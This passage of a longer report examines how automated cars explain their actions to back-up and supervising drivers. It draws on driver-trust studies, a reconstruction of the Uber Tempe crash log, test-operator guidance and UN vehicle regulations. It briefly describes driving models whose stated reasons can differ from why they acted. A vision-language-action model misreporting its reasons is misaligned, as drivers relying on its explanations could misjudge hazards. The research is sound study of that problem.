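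Researchers are also trying to strengthen the connection between what the car says and what it does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios, with rewards for faithful reasoning as well as for an accurate path. *Drive the Thoughts* instead checks, while the car is driving, whether the planned path does what the text says. This could be very useful to a back-up driver because it might catch a car that says "Waiting" as it pulls out. But the check can't establish why the car acted, so a car that said "Slowing for a pedestrian" while slowing for a junction could pass.

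### What wrong explanations do to trust

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people react to explanation errors when the driving is good. They showed 232 people simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw the same scene with three explanations, which the car spoke and displayed. One was accurate ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"). One gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third got both wrong, for example by saying the car was merging right when it was slowing down.

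| Average rating from 0 to 10, unless stated | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

When the car wrongly described what it was doing, confidence in its driving fell, even though the driving was identical. Confidence fell about 0.45 points further when the action it described would have caused an accident.

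Kaufman and colleagues found the fall in confidence surprising, but it may have been reasonable, depending on where the explanation came from. If the explanation is faithful, "a cyclist" means that the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, which is a good reason to doubt its driving. Uber's software made a very similar mistake in Tempe. If a separate program wrote the sentence, the error may have nothing to do with the driving. A listener can't tell which kind of explanation they are hearing.

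These viewers could catch the errors because they were watching the road and had nothing else to do. A back-up driver looking at a phone would not know that the "cyclist" was on foot. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether accurate explanations made people trust the car more than they would trust a silent one.

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested how inaccurate messages affect drivers who have to take over. Thirty people used a simulated Level 3 car in which a small humanoid robot spoke the messages. The robot was always accurate for half of them, while one in three pieces of information was wrong for the other half. On the first drive, the robot gave the action and the reason for it. On the second, it gave only a short message, and drivers could ask for more.

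Drivers took 2.45 seconds on average to take over with the inaccurate robot and 1.54 seconds with the accurate one. The researchers think drivers with the inaccurate robot needed the extra time to check what they had heard against the road. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the system.

The kind of message seemed to affect whether drivers obeyed a takeover request. With short messages, they obeyed the inaccurate robot less often than the accurate one, but with full explanations they obeyed both about equally. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's unreliability. After taking over from the inaccurate robot, drivers also reached a higher top speed if they had heard full explanations (56 mph against 53), which may be a sign of misplaced confidence.

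This conclusion rests on little evidence. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 takeover requests in the whole study. The full explanations always came first, so drivers may have been more sceptical on the second drive because they had had more time to notice the errors. Compliance with these requests is also an odd measure of trust, because a driver who distrusts an automated car has good reason to take the wheel.

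Neither study shows that explanations bring trust closer to the system's real reliability. In one, trust fell while the driving stayed good, and in the other, stated trust was about the same whether or not the information was accurate. In the earlier experiments where explanations changed trust, they mostly raised it, and a display of the planned path raised it even when the car had just failed to react to a hazard. People seem to trust a car more when its explanations sound right and less when they catch a mistake. Their trust would track the quality of the driving only if the explanations were faithful.

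### The Tempe log read aloud

The NTSB published a log of how Uber's software assessed Herzberg at each moment. The last column of this table adds an invented message for each entry, showing what the car would have said if it had reported that assessment accurately.

| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What the car could honestly have said |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | "Vehicle ahead on the left, not in our path." |
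| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | "Something on the left. Treating it as stationary." |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | "Stationary vehicle on the left." |
| 3.9 | Vehicle travelling in the next lane | "Vehicle in the next lane, going our way." |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | "Vehicle. Unknown object. Vehicle." |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | "Stationary bicycle on the left." |
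| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling in the next lane | "Bicycle in the next lane, going our way." |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | "Something in our lane. Steering round it." |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer round it | "Brake!" |
| 0.2 | Collision still expected | "Can't stop in time. Slowing down." |

The software kept changing its prediction because it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been each time it reclassified her. Without that record, it usually treated her as stationary. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, it predicted that she would follow her lane. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian anyway.

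Every message in the table is faithful, but none mentions anything in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car also couldn't have said them all, because 5.6 seconds is only long enough for about 14 words. If it had finished each sentence before reporting its latest conclusion, the operator would have heard that a vehicle was out of the way. Then, with two seconds left, the car would have started to say that a bicycle was going the same way, and it would have hit Herzberg before finishing that sentence.

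The effect of these messages would have depended on where the operator was looking. An operator watching the road could have seen a woman walking across it while the car described a vehicle travelling in the next lane. That mismatch would have been a clear warning almost four seconds before the impact. An operator looking at a phone would have taken the same messages as a reason not to look up.

The message at 1.5 seconds could have misled even an operator who was watching. The car had planned to steer round the object, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. An operator who believed the message might have waited for the car to steer. "Brake!" would have been good advice, especially as the car was about to hold back its own braking for a second, but it would have come too late for an operator who was looking down.

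The most useful warning would have been that the software couldn't identify an object, such as "Can't tell what's on the left." The car might have given this warning about three seconds before the impact, once the software had changed the object's label a few times. The NTSB calculated that an operator had to be braking fully about two seconds before the impact to stop in time. That estimate looks cautious, because a car braking that hard from 44 mph stops in about 21 metres, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at full speed. The warning would therefore have left the operator between one and two seconds to look up, understand and brake.

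But Uber's software could not have produced that warning. It kept discarding the record it needed to identify the vehicle, the unknown object and the bicycle as the same thing. With that record, it might have predicted Herzberg's path and braked by itself. Uber later changed the software to keep the record and to allow for people crossing between crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time.

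A car should probably warn its operator on weaker evidence than it needs to brake, because a false warning does less harm than a false emergency stop. But the operator would also have needed permission to act on such a warning. Uber expected its operators to intervene when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something.

The car could have played a more useful message before it reached that stretch of road: "This software doesn't account for people crossing between crosswalks." That was true on every lap, and the car could have played the message without detecting anyone. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, so the message would have warned of a likely danger. But the operator would probably have stopped listening to it by her 73rd lap.

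### When the vehicle has detected nothing

Uber's car tracked something for 5.6 seconds, but a car that doesn't detect a hazard at all can't report it, however it produces its explanations. A fixed message won't be triggered, and a commentary program won't mention the hazard. A language-and-action model may even write a reason to carry on. Manalu and colleagues give an example in which the reason for keeping in lane is that "no critical agent needs attention".

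Advocates of explanation can reply that if a car normally mentions every pedestrian, its silence about a visible one is a warning. This would work even for failures that no engineer foresaw, and it might have made the drivers on Volvo's test track doubt that the car would deal with the obstacle.

A driver can tell from the car's silence that it has missed a hazard only if the driver is watching and the car mentions hazards consistently. The need for consistency conflicts with the proposal that a car should explain only what its driver hasn't seen. Under that proposal, silence about a pedestrian could mean either that the driver had already seen the pedestrian or that the car hadn't.

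The driver also needs time to tell a missing message from a late one. If the car usually announces a pedestrian three seconds before reaching them, the driver can't tell that the message is missing until less than three seconds remain. A driver who sees someone in the road should brake without waiting to hear whether the car has detected them.

The closest test of this idea is Wang and colleagues' study of silent failures, in which drivers could notice a missing box around a pedestrian but were not clearly better at taking over. A missing sentence is probably harder to notice than a missing box, because the driver has to remember that the car should have spoken.

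## What test rules and car regulations require the driver to be told

Regulators already require some cars to tell the driver what they are about to do. But UN Regulation 171, the main international rule on cars with supervising drivers, does not require a car to explain why it is changing lanes. Neither its clauses on driver information nor the most detailed guidance for test fleets requires spoken messages.

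### What test fleets tell their operators

SAE International's first guidance on road-testing automated vehicles, J3018, appeared in 2015 and largely left out back-up drivers, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. SAE revised it in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash. The next edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), covers operator training and road tests at Levels 3 to 5.

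The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, gives more detail in its best practice for safety operators (AVSC, 2019), which is voluntary and covers Levels 4 and 5. SAE International (2020) set out to incorporate this best practice into J3018.

It relies on people to explain the system. In a classroom, operators learn what each type of sensor does well and badly, so that they can adjust their trust as conditions change. On a closed course, they watch the car respond to actors in scripted scenes. Then trainers introduce faults that the car can't handle, and the operators have to step in.

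At least once a day, managers brief the crew on software changes, the system's known limitations, recurring problems that updates haven't fixed, the route and the weather. At Uber, that briefing should have included the software's failure to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. A briefing leaves time for questions, which a message from a moving car may not. But the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the Tempe crash, so a better briefing would probably not have kept the operator's eyes on the road.

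AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. One of them, the co-driver, tells the operator about important objects and the state of the system, "clearly and concisely without hesitation". This is close to the narration that advocates want from the car itself.

The back-up driver and co-driver may talk only about operating the vehicle safely, which rules out the small talk that helped people keep watch in Mishler and Chen's experiment. The restriction makes sense for a co-driver who may have to report a missed cyclist at any moment, but a crew that obeys it could spend much of a quiet shift in silence.

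After each trip, the crew report anomalies and unplanned interventions to the engineers, and any new limitations go into the next crew's briefing. A test team can therefore learn from its operators' corrections even if the car can't understand speech.

AVSC also wants companies to monitor and record their operators. Depending on the system under test, the car should sound a warning when an operator looks away or seems less alert. If it can't, the company should periodically review the recordings. Reviews are much weaker than warnings because they happen too late to make a distracted operator look up, and a company may neglect them, as Uber did.

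The baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, with more or fewer breaks depending on the roads and the maturity of the system. Stanton thinks people can keep up constant vigilance for 20 minutes, a sixth of that time.

In Britain, *PAS 1884* (2021), a guide from the national standards body BSI, covers operators' responsibilities, selection, training, skills tests and refresher courses. It also applies to operators who stand outside the vehicle and keep it in sight, according to BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*. These operators would need a radio or handheld device to hear any spoken messages from the car. Under the British government's code of practice for trials, operators should also understand the limits of the technology they are testing.

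California's testing rules, as quoted by AVSC, define "disengagement" to cover cases where the technology detects its own failure and cases where safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. In the second case, the driver may have to recognise the need without any message from the car.

### What a supervising driver must be told

A manufacturer must satisfy *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) to get approval for a Level 2 system. The regulation comes from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules are used well beyond Europe. The United States does not use this approval system, so the regulation would not have applied to the Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

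Under the 2024 text, the car must inform or warn the driver about:

- whether the system is active or on standby
- any manoeuvre in progress, and any that the car intends to start itself or wants the driver to confirm
- anything the driver needs to do, such as check a mirror
- limits of the system that the car has reached or detects ahead
- faults it has detected.

The messages can use sight, sound or touch, so speech is allowed but not required. For a proposed manoeuvre, only a visual signal is compulsory.

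Before the car starts a manoeuvre itself, the driver must have enough notice to react, which the 2024 text sets at three seconds or more "where possible". At an ordinary speaking rate, "Moving left, lane closed ahead" takes two seconds to say, leaving the driver one second to object. Three seconds is enough to notice that the car is about to change lanes, but based on Zhang and colleagues' 3.5-second threshold, it is hardly enough to judge whether the car should.

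The regulation requires the car to have a reason for any manoeuvre it asks the driver to confirm, and to check that the reason still exists before starting the manoeuvre, but it does not require the car to tell the driver the reason. A car could show the same arrow for overtaking a lorry as for leaving the motorway, so a driver who saw only the arrow couldn't tell that the car had misread a sign.

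Some other clauses come closer to requiring the car to give reasons. If the car is about to corner unusually hard, it must show the driver what situation is coming up, such as a sharp bend. If the driver tries to switch on a feature that a fault has disabled, the car must report the fault. Its messages must also encourage drivers to understand what it intends to do with the controls. But when the car reaches one of its limits, it may only have to show that it has gone into standby. This tells the driver that the car has stopped helping, but not why, for example that it can no longer detect the lane markings.

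The closest the regulation comes to dialogue is a request for confirmation, in which the car proposes a lane change and the driver must have time to approve it. If the driver does nothing, the car stays in its lane. The driver can therefore prevent the lane change, but the regulation provides no way to ask the reason for it.

UNECE also recognises that a car can't detect all its own limits. The manufacturer must list the undetectable ones for the approval authority and explain why the system is still safe. It must also give drivers free information about the system's capabilities and limits, such as through a video or website. UNECE admits that it can't guarantee that drivers will study or understand this material. Even understanding it might not be enough, since telling drivers about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes on Volvo's test track.

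### Longer stretches without hands on the wheel

The rules on manoeuvres that the car starts itself have changed since 2024. A first series of amendments, summarised in UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), provides for such manoeuvres and lets some systems skip the usual requests to hold the wheel. The amendments came into force in September 2025. For systems approved under the original version, regulators removed the references to these manoeuvres because the references could mislead. UNECE reports that all 41 parties present, of the 61 that apply the regulation, voted for the removal.

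A second series followed in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UNECE reports that when a working party discussed the draft, Norway's representative welcomed its stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about extending hands-off driving and letting the car start more manoeuvres. He thought these changes might bring driver assistance too close to full automated driving. A separate proposal would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads that resemble motorways (UNECE, 2026).

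These changes strengthen the case for explanation, because drivers may not know the reason for a lane change they didn't order.

### How the car must check attention

Under the 2024 text, a car must monitor the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. Above 10 km/h, it must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds off it, or up to ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The table shows how soon the car must respond when the driver looks away and doesn't look back.

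| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance travelled at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 156 metres |
| 8 seconds | Ask more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 250 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take back control | 407 metres |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 563 metres |

Uber's car was a test vehicle, outside the scope of this regulation. Its recordings show that the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds. A car following this timetable would have begun to stop more than eight seconds before the operator looked up again.

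Her last look down is a harder case because the first request would have been due only about one second before the impact, when she looked up anyway. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances like hers, for example by prompting the driver immediately, but lets them choose the method. How well they do this may matter more than the five-second limit.

None of these checks would have flagged the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track while looking at the obstacle. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish text of the amended regulation, still acknowledges that monitoring can't directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task.

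### When a Level 3 car wants its driver back

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which make the driver a fallback-ready user. UNECE's *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* raised the systems' maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

The car has to check that the user is available, but not that they are watching the road. Two signs of availability within the past 30 seconds, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement, are enough, so Uber's operator would probably have passed the check while watching her television show.

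A takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. According to UNECE, the car must also switch off anything the user has been watching on its own screen as soon as it makes the request. That probably gets attention faster than a sentence would, but it doesn't help if the user is looking at a phone. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in that time.

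The regulation does not require the car to tell the driver whether it needs help because of roadworks, heavy rain or a broken sensor. Carsten and Martens think the car should give the reason, but a rule requiring this would also have to limit how long the explanation can be, because long explanations could distract drivers, as they did in Wiehr and colleagues' experiment.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicles from small cars to buses and lorries (UNECE, 2026). Draft guidance described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) has a part on how these systems and their users interact, but the guidance can't create new obligations, so any duty to explain would have to come from the rules themselves.

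In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA wants the fallback user's role to be transparent and consistent across different sets of rules. It also warns regulators not to underestimate the demands they place on people who supervise these systems.

### What carmakers have added

Carmakers can tell drivers more than the rules require. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software has shown the car's planned path on a screen for years, and by 2023 it also gave short reasons for some lane changes, such as following the route. But under Regulation 171, the dashboard does not count as a place where a supervising driver should be looking, so a driver who studied such a display for five seconds would get a request to look at the road.

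Conversational assistants have also reached ordinary cars. Tesla began adding the chatbot Grok in 2025, but said at the launch that Grok could not give the car commands, so a driver could not use it to tell the car to wait for a pedestrian.

In 2024 the British developer Wayve came closer to the driving-lesson model with LINGO-2, a system that drives and comments on its driving. Wayve tested it on public roads and, in simulation, showed it answering questions and following simple instructions in everyday language. The company said it still had to establish how closely the comments matched the system's decisions.

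A voice that uses a language model could be awkward to get approved, because Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to list and explain all the system's messages in the documents they submit. A manufacturer can easily list twenty fixed phrases, but a language model can produce a sentence that nobody has listed. The manufacturer might have to use fixed phrases for anything that affects safety and keep the free conversation separate, so the driver would be talking to something that doesn't control the car.
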